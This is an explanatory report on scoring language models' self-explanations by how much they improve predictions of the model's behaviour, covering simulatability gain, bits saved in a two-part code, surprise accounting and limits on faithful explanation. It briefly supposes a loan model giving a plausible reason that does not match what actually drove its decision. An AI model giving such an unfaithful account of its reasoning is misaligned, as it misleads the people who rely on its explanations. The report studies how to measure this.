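# Measuring self-explanations by the predictive information they carry about behaviour

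## What does it mean to score an explanation by prediction?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it is given. People now use these models for decisions about patients and borrowers, and when a user asks for the reason behind an answer, the model usually gives one. A self-explanation is text that a model generates to explain its answer, whether it comes before the answer (a "chain of thought") or after it. The fluency of a self-explanation doesn't show how good it is. One proposal is to give the explanation to someone who must predict the model's answer to a related question, and measure how much the prediction improves.

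### A refused loan

Suppose a bank gives a language model an application for a $20,000 loan. The applicant earns $41,000 a year, has held the same job for three years, and was late paying two credit-card bills last winter. The model refuses the loan. When the bank asks why, the model writes that it refused because of the late payments and that the income was sufficient. Would the model still refuse if the late payments were removed from the application and nothing else changed?

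A predictor, who may be a person or another model, has to answer that question twice. The first time, the predictor sees the original application, the refusal and the changed application. Late payments matter to lenders, but so does a loan of nearly half a year's income, and the predictor may well be torn. The second time, the predictor has the same material plus the explanation, and now approval looks much more likely. The bank then runs the changed application through the model to see which guess was right. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts the procedure in symbols. Write x for the original input, y for the model's answer, e for the explanation and x′ for the changed input. The predictor P gives first P(x, y, x′) and then P(x, y, e, x′). Only e differs, so over many trials a difference in success comes from the explanation. (A person who guesses twice may also improve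 with practice; a model that starts afresh each time does not.)

The model that makes the loan decisions is the explained model, and the changed application is a follow-up input, which most papers call a "counterfactual". A predictor may get a single follow-up input right by luck, so a real test uses many. They also have to be close to the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) requires inputs similar enough that a faithful explanation of the first answer should help predict the others. An explanation that mentions late credit-card payments doesn't help predict the model's decision on a shipping company's mortgage, and it would be unfair to mark the explanation down for that.

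The explanation e does not have to come from the explained model. Researchers have long built outside tools for the same job. LIME, for example, tries many small variations of one input, records the outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum that shows which features push the decision which way. Other tools read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it works. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools of this sort and found that predictors who had them did no better than a predictor who had only the transcript of the model's behaviour. A self-explanation is scored in the same way as a table of weights, but it is written by the explained model. That model might have some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks, or it might only be good at writing the sort of reason that people give for refusing loans.

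### Why not check the explanation directly?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness and plausibility must be kept separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. Any loan officer would find the explanation about late payments plausible, but it could still be false of this model, which may have reacted to the applicant's postcode. This report is about a third property, predictive value, which is how much the explanation improves a predictor's guesses about the model's behaviour.

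Measuring faithfulness directly requires something to compare the explanation with, and, as Karvonen and colleagues observe, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. Even if the bank owns the model, it may find only billions of numbers in it, none labelled "late payments". Human judges can't grade the explanation either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can compile an answer key.

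The bank can run the model again on the changed application and see whether the model approves it. A prediction test therefore replaces a question that nobody can settle with one that another run of the model can settle. Researchers disagree about how much of the original question the new one covers.

### Where the test came from

Predictability in this sense is called "simulatability", a term that originally had a stricter meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defined a model as simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A short decision tree meets this standard, but a large one does not, as Lipton noted, and a language model is far too large to meet it.

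*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two tests for human subjects, neither of which requires them to work through the model's calculations. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one, such as what a rejected applicant would need in order to get a loan. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) has the experimenters make the change and the subjects predict the new output, which is far easier to run on a large scale than asking people to invent edits.

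Hase and Bansal also controlled for several ways such a test can go wrong. A LIME explanation displays the model's predicted output, so a subject who sees it while predicting that output can just copy it. They therefore tested subjects on different cases from the ones explained. They measured each subject's accuracy before and after seeing the explanations. They also required a guess on every item, so that an explanation could not look good by covering only a few easy ones. Finally, they chose cases on which the model was right and wrong equally often, so that subjects could not do well by solving the task themselves and assuming the model had solved it too.

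Thirty-two students gave 2,166 responses in tests of five kinds of explanation, using film reviews and census records. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points, and explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on changed inputs by about 9.5. No other effect was distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error were roughly ten points either way, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", but these ratings did not predict whether a student then guessed correctly. This is some evidence, from a small sample, that an explanation can seem plausible without helping people predict what a system will do.

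Algorithms produced all five kinds of explanation; the models did not write them about themselves. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the test to explanations that models write in ordinary language, with a correction for those that give the answer away. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied it to language models with a different scoring rule. Human annotators judge whether the explanation logically implies an answer to each follow-up question. Among the questions where it does, the score is the share for which the implied answer matches the model's real one. This measures how far a reader can rely on what an explanation implies, but not how much the explanation helped, because there is no round without the explanation for comparison. For example, if a model approves nearly everybody, almost any explanation that implies approval will score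 well.

### Gain, and gain as a share of what was possible

Mayne and colleagues keep the round without the explanation. Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. Then

simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalized simulatability gain (NSG) = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose the predictor gets 160 of 200 changed loan applications right without the explanations and 174 right with them. Its accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.87, a gain of 0.07. It made 40 errors without the explanations and 14 fewer with them, so NSG is 14/40 = 0.35. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they made no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means they made prediction less accurate.

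NSG divides by the room for improvement because a predictor who starts at 92% can gain at most eight points, however good the explanation, while one who starts at 50% can gain fifty. But Mayne and colleagues warn that the variance grows when this denominator is small. If the predictor already gets 196 of the 200 right, two more correct guesses give an NSG of 0.5 and two fewer give −0.5. The scale is also asymmetric, since NSG cannot exceed 1 but a fall in accuracy from 98% to 90% gives −4.

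### From right guesses to bits

Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of approval at 60% without the explanation and 95% with it, and the model approves. Both guesses count as right, so the gain in accuracy is zero, even though the explanation made the predictor more confident in the correct answer. Measuring that improvement requires collecting the predictor's probabilities and scoring them.

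Information theory provides a scale based on the lengths of codes. Suppose the bank wants to record the model's decisions as a string of 0s and 1s from which they can be recovered exactly. Short codewords are scarce, because there are only two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. High probabilities are scarce in the same way, since at most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and at most four can have 1/4 or more. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) explains that codes and probabilities correspond exactly. For any set of probabilities there is a code that uses −log₂ p bits, rounded up, for an outcome of probability p, and every usable code corresponds to a set of probabilities. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Fractions of a bit are meaningful too,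 because a code for a long list of decisions needs to round up only the total.

The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. For the approval, the log loss is 0.74 bits at 60% and 0.07 bits at 95%, so the explanation reduced it by 0.66 bits. Had the model refused, the explanation would have increased the log loss by three bits, from 1.32 to 4.32, because log loss penalises confident errors heavily.

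Entropy is the average log loss of the best possible predictor, and so measures the uncertainty that is really there. Claude Shannon introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), with a proof that, apart from the choice of unit, only one formula meets three modest requirements for a measure of uncertainty. For a yes/no outcome with probabilities p and q = 1 − p, it is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

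If the model approves half of all applications, the entropy is one bit per decision. If it approves 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and a record of a thousand decisions can be compressed from a thousand bits to about 470. If it approves all of them, the entropy is zero because every decision is certain.

A predictor gets the lowest average log loss by stating the true probabilities. When the model approves 90% of applications, a predictor who always says 90% loses 0.47 bits per decision, while one who always says 50% loses one bit and one who always says 99% loses 0.68. So log loss rewards predictors for reporting what they believe. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a set of yes/no tests for explanations, scores its predictor this way and then subtracts the entropy of the explained model's own answer. The subtraction matters because a language model can answer the same question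 differently on different runs. If it approves one application on seven runs out of ten, its randomness alone gives even a perfect predictor an average loss of 0.88 bits per run.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the predictor knows something else. Take a large number of refused applications and delete the late payments from all of them. Suppose the model now approves half, so that the entropy is one bit. Suppose also that in half of the cases the model had blamed the late payments, and it approves 90% of those, while in the other half it had blamed a low income, and it approves only 10%. Whichever explanation the predictor reads, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The difference is the mutual information between the explanation E and the new decision Y:

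I(Y; E) = H(Y) − H(Y | E) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Scholarpedia's article *Mutual information* describes this quantity as the expected drop in the number of yes/no questions needed to guess the outcome. In a full loan test, both entropies would also be conditional on the original application, the refusal and the changed application, because the predictor has those in both rounds.

Shannon showed that knowing one thing never increases the average uncertainty about another, so mutual information cannot be negative. NSG can be negative because it depends on how an actual predictor uses the explanations, while entropy assumes the best possible predictor, one who knows how the model's explanations relate to its decisions. Suppose a model approves exactly when its explanation implies a refusal, and refuses exactly when it implies an approval. If each happens half the time, its explanations carry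 a full bit about every decision, but a predictor who believes them is always wrong.

Statisticians had already used code length to judge hypotheses. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, noted that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model assumed to have produced them, and proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description. (Wallace and Boulton had published a closely related method ten years earlier, according to Grünwald.) If we treat an explanation as the hypothesis and a language model's decisions as the observations, the explanation is good to the extent that it reduces the number of bits needed to write down the decisions. Rissanen's method also counted the bits needed to state the hypothesis itself, which both NSG and mutual information leave out.

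## How can an explanation's worth be written as a saving in bits?

Suppose the bank has to send an auditor an exact record of its model's decisions on a batch of changed applications. The auditor already has the applications, and the two have agreed on a code. The bank can send the decisions alone. It can also begin with an explanation of how the model decides, and then send the decisions in a code that gives short codewords to whatever the explanation makes likely. This is a two-part code, and its length is

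L(E) + L(D | E)

Here L(E) is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation E, and L(D | E) is the number it takes to state the decisions D to someone who has read E. If L(D) is the length of the decisions alone, the explanation saves

L(D) − L(D | E) − L(E)

A false explanation makes the record longer, because decisions that are unlikely under the explanation have long codewords. The record is still accurate, since its second part specifies every decision.

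The second term is easier to settle. Grünwald notes that once a predictor who has read the explanation gives each decision a probability, there is only one reasonable code for the decisions. Under that code, L(D | E) is −log₂ P(D | E), the sum of the predictor's log losses. The first term has no obvious code, and the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another.

### A rule that predicts the model

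Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, wrote this trade-off as a formula for language models. They began from a definition that Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had given for image classifiers: an explanation is a rule that predicts how a black box responds to certain inputs. In symbols, the model is a function

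M : X × R → Y

from an input and a source of randomness to an output, and the rule is a function

B : X → F

from the same inputs to some feature of the output. (Holtzman and colleagues call B itself a "behavior"; here it is a rule, and behaviour means the outputs.) "The model approves exactly when there are no late payments" is a rule of this kind, which turns each application into a predicted yes or no.

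How much the rule reveals depends on which inputs arrive, so the formula needs a distribution D over inputs and over the model's randomness. The rule's worth is then the mutual information between its prediction and the model's output:

I(M(X, R); B(X)) = H(M(X, R)) − H(M(X, R) | B(X))

This formula assumes the predictor knows only the rule's verdict, so it can count information that a real predictor already had as part of the rule's worth. Fong and Vedaldi give the example of a rule that a robin classifier answers "robin" exactly when the picture shows a robin. The rule may be accurate, but anyone who knows what the classifier is for would already expect it.

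Mutual information alone has an awkward winner. If the model ignores its randomness and always gives the same output for the same input, the most informative rule is a copy of the model. It leaves no uncertainty at all, and the bank understands its model no better than before. Holtzman and colleagues call this case degenerate, and they bring in a charge for length to deal with it. Their first attempt adds the length of the rule to the length of the model's outputs on every possible input, given the rule. They reject it because nobody wants to encode everything a model could conceivably produce. Their final objective is to choose the rule B that minimizes

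|C(B)| + α H(M(X, R) | B(X))

where |C(B)| is the rule's length in an agreed code C and α is a weight. They suggest a larger α when there are many outputs to encode, and it is natural to read α as the number of decisions that the rule will help to record. Apart from that weight, this is the two-part code again, with an average in place of an actual record. (The average has to come from a limited number of runs, which is a problem of its own.)

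Counting an explanation's length against it delays the point at which a copy of the model becomes the best explanation, but doesn't prevent it. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 128 billion bits to copy. A 400-bit rule that leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per decision is the better explanation until the record reaches about 270 billion decisions. After that the copy is better, because its total stays fixed while the rule's errors keep adding bits. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, so a better rule can't avoid this problem entirely. Surprise accounting uses much the same calculation for explanations of a model's internal computations.

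### Forty words against a thousand decisions

Suppose that, without an explanation, a predictor predicts 70% of the changed applications correctly and always assigns 70% probability to its answer. Its average log loss is 0.881 bits per follow-up. With the explanation, it is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% probability, so its average loss falls to 0.469 bits. The explanation therefore saves 0.412 bits per follow-up.

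The explanation is forty words long. If it is written in a code with 1,024 equally likely words, each word takes ten bits and the whole explanation takes 400. The total saving first covers those 400 bits at the 971st follow-up.

| Follow-ups | Decisions alone (bits) | Explanation plus decisions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 400.5 |
| 100 | 88 | 447 |
| 971 | 855.7 | 855.4 |
| 10,000 | 8,813 | 5,090 |

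In accuracy terms, the explanation removes 20 of every 30 errors, so NSG is 67%, but it saves only 47% of the bits (0.412 out of 0.881). The saving in bits is smaller because each remaining error adds more bits, 3.3 at 90% confidence compared with 1.7 at 70%.

If the predictor reads the same explanation and makes the same guesses, but says "99.9%" each time, it is still right 90% of the time and NSG is still 67%. But each error now adds ten bits of loss, and the average loss rises to about 1.0 bit. That is worse than the 0.881 bits without any explanation, and no better than tossing a coin and saying "50%". No number of follow-ups will save enough bits to offset the forty words. The cause may be the predictor, or an explanation that described a tendency as if it had no exceptions. We can't separate these causes from the loss in bits alone, because it measures the explanation and its reader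 together.

Measured gains can look very small on this scale. For the small model Qwen 3 0.6B, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations raised a predictor's accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%, an NSG of 11%. If the predictor had stated those percentages as its confidence on every question, the explanations would have saved 0.04 bits per follow-up, or about 4%. At that rate, a 400-bit explanation would take roughly 10,000 follow-ups to save as many bits as it contains.

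### Which inputs count

These figures are averages over a set of follow-ups, so they depend on which follow-ups are chosen. Suppose the explanation concerns late payments, only one follow-up in ten changes them, and the explanation saves no bits on the other nine. The average saving then drops from 0.412 bits to 0.041, even though the model and the explanation are the same. It would take about 9,700 follow-ups, instead of 971, to save as many bits as it takes to encode the forty words.

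One candidate distribution is the mix of inputs the model receives in use. Another is the mechanistic distribution, as Holtzman and colleagues call it, in which every possible input is equally likely. Almost every possible string of characters is gibberish, so a rule does well under this distribution only if it predicts how the model responds to gibberish. That may be useful to a researcher who wants to reverse-engineer the whole model, but it is of little use to a bank.

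Small changes to realistic inputs can also produce unrealistic ones. Fong and Vedaldi used an algorithm to find the part of a photograph that mattered most to a classifier, by searching for the smallest region whose removal would change the classifier's answer. In one case the algorithm drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup instead of removing the object. No ordinary photograph contains such a pattern, so the change in the answer was little help in understanding how the classifier treats ordinary pictures. An explanation of loan decisions would have the same problem if the follow-ups included applicants with a negative age.

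### What forty words cost

Ten bits a word was a convenient choice, and other ways of counting are at least as defensible. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, compared two ways to count the bits in short written descriptions that turn a general vision model into a classifier. The first treats every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as equally likely, so every token takes the same number of bits. The second uses minus the log of the probability that a language model gives to the text, so ordinary phrases take fewer bits than odd ones. The second method suits the bank and the auditor well if both have the same language model, because either can then decode the message.

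Forty English words come to about 240 characters, or 60 tokens at four characters each. If every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 is given the same number of bits, each takes 15.6, so the explanation takes 937 bits and breaks even after about 2,270 follow-ups. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.56 nats per token, or 3.69 bits, for the language model Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories. If explanations are about as predictable as stories, the same forty words take 222 bits and break even after about 540 follow-ups.

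Even with one shared model, the number of bits needed to encode an explanation depends on what the reader has already seen. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used a Gemini model to measure the question "Does this input contain hate speech?" and found that it took about a third fewer bits after a sentence announcing the topic than with nothing before it. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that in many kinds of text the bits per character keep falling until about 10,000 characters have come before, and that estimates from different language models are close late in a long text but differ noticeably over the first hundred characters. So a forty-word explanation on its own takes many bits, and the number is uncertain. It takes fewer after the application and the refusal, because an auditor who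 has just read about two late payments half expects to hear of them again.

An explanation's code length can also be based on human judgements. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) weighs hypotheses in ordinary English by a prior probability, and adjusts that prior to fit people's judgements. The negative logarithm of the prior is a code length, which is shorter for explanations that people find natural.

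*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2ᵏ rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A code that shortens some explanations therefore has to lengthen others. The two sides have to fix the code in advance, because someone who chose it after reading the explanation could give that explanation a one-bit codeword and claim a large saving. The choice of code matters less for very long records. According to a theorem that Grünwald describes, the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by no more than a constant, however long the data. But that constant could easily exceed the few hundred bits at stake in the loan example, and Grünwald warns that the theorem has little bearing on small samples.

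### One answer or a general rule

Take the cheaper price of 222 bits and suppose that the explanation is perfect, so that the predictor never errs again. It still can't save more than 0.881 bits per follow-up, because that is all the uncertainty there was. It needs at least 252 follow-ups to break even. But an explanation of one refusal applies to one application and its near variants. With twenty variants, the most it can save is 17.6 bits, about the price of five tokens. An explanation of a single yes/no answer will hardly ever repay its length, whatever its quality. (The limit is looser when the behaviour to be recorded is richer than yes or no. A whole refusal letter may cost hundreds of bits, and a good explanation could save many of them at once.)

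A general rule avoids this limit because its bits are counted only once. "I refuse anyone who has paid late in the past year" takes no more bits to state than a reason for one refusal, and it applies to every application. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that a two-part code can store a repeating pattern in the hypothesis instead of duplicating it in the data. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) gives real numbers for puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. For one puzzle, replacing a minimal description of the grids with the correct rule lengthened the hypothesis from 18 bits to 127 and shortened the data from 12,359 bits to 1,711. That calculation counts each example ten times, a weight that has the same effect as α. Without it, the data would have shrunk by about 1,065 bits, still far more than the 109 extra bits for the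 rule.

The bits in an explanation of a model's internals can be divided in the same way. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary is counted once, while the list of active entries grows with every token. For one autoencoder on the small language model GPT-2, they put the list at 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the activations themselves, though the list loses some detail.

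Explanations of single answers can get some of the same saving. If the bank and the auditor agree on a list of eight standard reasons, all equally common, each explanation takes three bits to send. If it helps as much as the forty words did, then after eight follow-ups it has saved at least as many bits as it took to send. Most of the wording is now in the list, which the bank sends only once.

There is a catch in all these break-even points. They assume that the predictor learns nothing from the record itself and is still losing 0.881 bits on the ten-thousandth decision. This holds for a test in which a model starts afresh on each question. It doesn't hold for an auditor who reads the decisions in order and, after a few hundred, has probably noticed what late payments do. For an ideal predictor, who learns from every decision and knows how explanations and decisions tend to go together,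 the saving disappears altogether:

H(E) + H(Y₁, …, Yₙ | E) = H(E, Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≥ H(Y₁, …, Yₙ)

With an ideal predictor, describing the explanation and the decisions together can't take fewer bits, on average, than describing the decisions alone. An explanation can save more bits than it takes to describe only because real predictors learn slowly, have too few decisions to learn from, or cannot infer the rule from the decisions alone.

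### Should length count at all?

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe itself, using a reward that, like NSG, leaves out L(E). In one task, the model had learned to imitate the flips of various biased coins and had to state each coin's bias. The reward was the log likelihood of the model's own flips under the stated bias, which is −L(D | E). Leaving out L(E) loses little when the whole explanation is one number.

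When explanations are free text, leaving out their length creates a loophole. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) defines the value of a prompt, for a model that answers without a separate thinking stage, as log₂ of P(z | p)/P(z), the number of bits by which the prompt p shortens the description of the output z. The prompt's own length isn't counted, so, as Pass points out, a prompt that merely gives the model a random string to repeat gets credit for nearly the string's full length. An "explanation" that listed the model's decisions on every follow-up would score equally well. Pass responds that the burden is on whoever declares which output counts.

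Subtracting an explanation's length from its saving mostly closes the loophole, but it only reduces the list's net saving to about zero, since the list is about as long as the saving it produces. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, discuss the corresponding case in the theory of algorithms, where the first part of a two-part description is the data itself and the second part is empty. The total is as short as any description can be, but the first part is "too specific", because it includes all the accidents of the data. Among descriptions of equal total length, they prefer the one with the shortest first part.

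An explanation's length also affects how well it works on new cases. Madras and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the best instruction for a model labelling online comments as hate speech. When the search rewarded accuracy alone, it found a long sentence about hatred towards groups "based on characteristics such as race, religion, ethnicity", with error rates of 8.7% on the comments used in the search and 14.1% on new ones. When it also rewarded instructions that were probable under the language model, it found "Is this hate speech?", with error rates of 13.1% and 11.2% respectively. This is only one small dataset, but the result is consistent with some of the longer sentence's extra words fitting accidents in the examples.

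The argument against subtracting an explanation's length from its score is that most tests have far too few follow-ups. With twenty per explanation, every explanation of ordinary length scores below zero, an empty explanation scores best, and the ranking of the rest depends almost entirely on their word counts. A common compromise is to limit length instead. For rules in ordinary language, Pres and colleagues asked the model for two or three sentences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarized people's choices between pairs of texts as a short list of principles. It capped the number of principles and dropped any that were relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

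A limit on length does not reward an explanation for being shorter than the limit. In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices. A language model agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the principles and 66% with them, but taking the opposite of the unaided model's choices would have matched 73%. A penalty for length would have favoured that one-line rule over a list of principles.

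A length limit is therefore the more sensible control for explanations of single answers, while for a general rule that will apply to thousands of cases, it is reasonable to subtract the explanation's length in bits from the saving. In either case, reporting the length and the saving per follow-up separately is more informative than reporting only their difference. A bank with 300 applications a year and a bank with three million could then each work out whether the same forty-word explanation would save more bits in total than it takes to encode.

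## How much must be said to explain a model's behaviour completely?

The forty-word explanation in the loan example left some uncertainty about every decision. A copy of the model would leave none, but it would be far too long to read. A short explanation might still account for everything the model does. Whether one exists depends on the model and on what we mean by accounting for its behaviour.

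### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton (2024) worked through a case small enough to explain completely in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a group that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. Surprise accounting measures how surprising a fact about a system remains once someone has the explanation, and adds the coincidences that the explanation itself contains:

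total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, and the sum has the same form as a two-part code.

Hilton's system is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It contains AND gates, which output TRUE when both inputs are TRUE; OR gates, which output TRUE when at least one is; and NOT gates, which reverse a single input. All eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final gate combines their outputs. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE on every input. Each of the 256 possible inputs could have produced either output, so without an explanation the surprise is 256 bits.

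A very simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so stating the pattern takes 15 more bits. The pattern implies that counterparts in the first layer are always opposites, a correlation of −1. They stay opposites through the next layer if one half has an AND where the other has an OR, but if the two gates are the same, the correlation disappears. Since the explanation does not yet include any pattern in the AND and OR gates, the two cases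 count as equally likely, and the correlation halves at each of three layers, to −0.125. That raises the chance that the last gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this for seven pairs of gates takes seven bits. With this added, each gate in the bottom half always outputs the opposite of its matching gate in the top half, so the two halves always have opposite outputs. Since one of those outputs is always TRUE, the last OR gate always outputs TRUE.

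| Explanation | Its own surprise (bits) | Surprise left in the outputs (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| … and the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates saves almost nothing by itself, since describing it takes 15 bits and removes only 15.08 bits of surprise. But the last step would not work without it. Someone who judged each addition by its immediate saving could easily have stopped at 107 bits.

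Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying it in negated form, so there should be no further pattern to find. The 23 bits correspond to the 23 two-way choices in this construction: seven gates, 15 pairs of inputs and the last gate. The count also depends on an assumption about what else the circuit could have been. With four equally likely kinds of gate, identifying the OR would have taken two bits instead of one. In a discussion of the post, Hilton called the choice of assumption somewhat arbitrary and said the problem remained unresolved.

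Surprise accounting also determines when a lookup table is an acceptable explanation. A table of the circuit's 256 outputs takes as many bits as it saves, as does a list of the bank's decisions. But if a network has memorised a thousand unrelated yes/no facts, a thousand-bit list gives the lowest possible total, and ARC accepts the table as "good enough" in such cases.

### Explaining why

"It always outputs TRUE" describes the circuit's behaviour perfectly in four words without mentioning any gates. A reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, the method that descended from Rissanen's proposal. The author replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting is instead used to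 explain why the original circuit behaves as it does.

Like minimum description length, a score based on prediction gives no credit for information that doesn't improve prediction. If a bank's model approved everybody, the explanation "I approve every application" would allow perfect prediction, and adding the reason for the approvals would not raise the score.

Hilton's explanations also differ from self-explanations because they are facts about the wiring that a person found by inspecting it. ARC uses mathematical explanations in place of natural-language ones. To calculate the total surprise of "I refused because of the late payments", someone would first have to translate the sentence into a statement about the model's billions of parameters. So the 23 bits indicate how much information it can take to explain a mechanism, but they can't be compared with the 400 bits of the forty-word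 explanation.

Explaining why a system behaves as it does can take more bits than specifying the system. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits and are enough to calculate what any starting grid will do. But the only explanation for a certain correlation between cells might be the behaviour of one pattern of 250 cells, which could take 250 bits to specify, one for each cell.

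### The shortest complete description

A complete description of behaviour alone has a definite minimum length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the list itself. The conditional complexity C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x, and the complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate these quantities in general, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

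*The Limits of AI Explainability* shows that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. This is nearly true by definition, because a function that agrees with the model on every input is the same function. The paper's stronger theorem, about random yes/no functions, can't be right. It states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could list three quarters of the table and give the more common remaining answer for everything else. It would be about a quarter shorter than the table and wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. So even for a function with no pattern, accuracy falls gradually as the explanation gets shorter.

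The shortest complete description of a real model may be far smaller than its parameters. In a 2026 post on its research, ARC discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed is enough to specify the finished network completely. But this program would hardly help anyone who wanted to know why AlphaZero gave up a bishop, because they would have to repeat the training to get the answer from it. ARC tentatively suggests describing such a network by a series of programs, each longer and faster to run than the one before.

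### A lower limit for good models

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a theorem that connects the length of a complete explanation to how well the model performs. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic term, it is

E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[|e_X|] ≥ E[C(Y | X)]

where E is an average over the situations in which the model works. X is an input and Y is the output that the environment supplies for it, such as a question and a reply that a person actually wrote. Q(Y | X) is the probability that the model gives to that reply, so the first term is the model's average log loss, which Suzuki and Wang call its expected logarithmic perplexity. (Until now, log loss has measured how well a predictor guesses the model's outputs. Here it measures how well the model predicts its environment, and a good model has a low one.)

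The second term is the average length in bits of e_X, a completely faithful explanation of what the model does on input X. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a program fixed in advance can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output to any precision. Each input has its own explanation, and an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as any of these, give or take a constant. The right-hand side is the average conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the outputs, which measures how complex the environment is.

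The proof builds a program that outputs Y when given X, using the explanation, a codeword for Y and a fixed decoder. The explanation supplies the model's probabilities, which define a code in which Y takes about −log₂ Q(Y | X) bits. The decoder turns the codeword back into Y. The whole program can't be shorter than the shortest program that outputs Y when given X. The logarithmic term covers the extra bits that mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins, and the constant covers the decoder and the program that interprets the explanation.

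Suzuki and Wang call the result a "quadrilemma" because a complex environment, a good model, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness can't all be had at once. They assume only that a text has to be reasonably short for anyone to understand it, and don't try to define interpretability.

### How strong is the limit?

The theorem doesn't constrain explanations of the bank's model, because any explanation is long enough to satisfy the inequality. The model outputs a single word, "approve" or "refuse", and a program that prints one of two words needs about one bit beyond the constant. If the model always refuses a given application, all the output probabilities follow from "it refuses". That makes "it refuses" a completely faithful explanation for that application, even though it doesn't mention late payments or any other reason.

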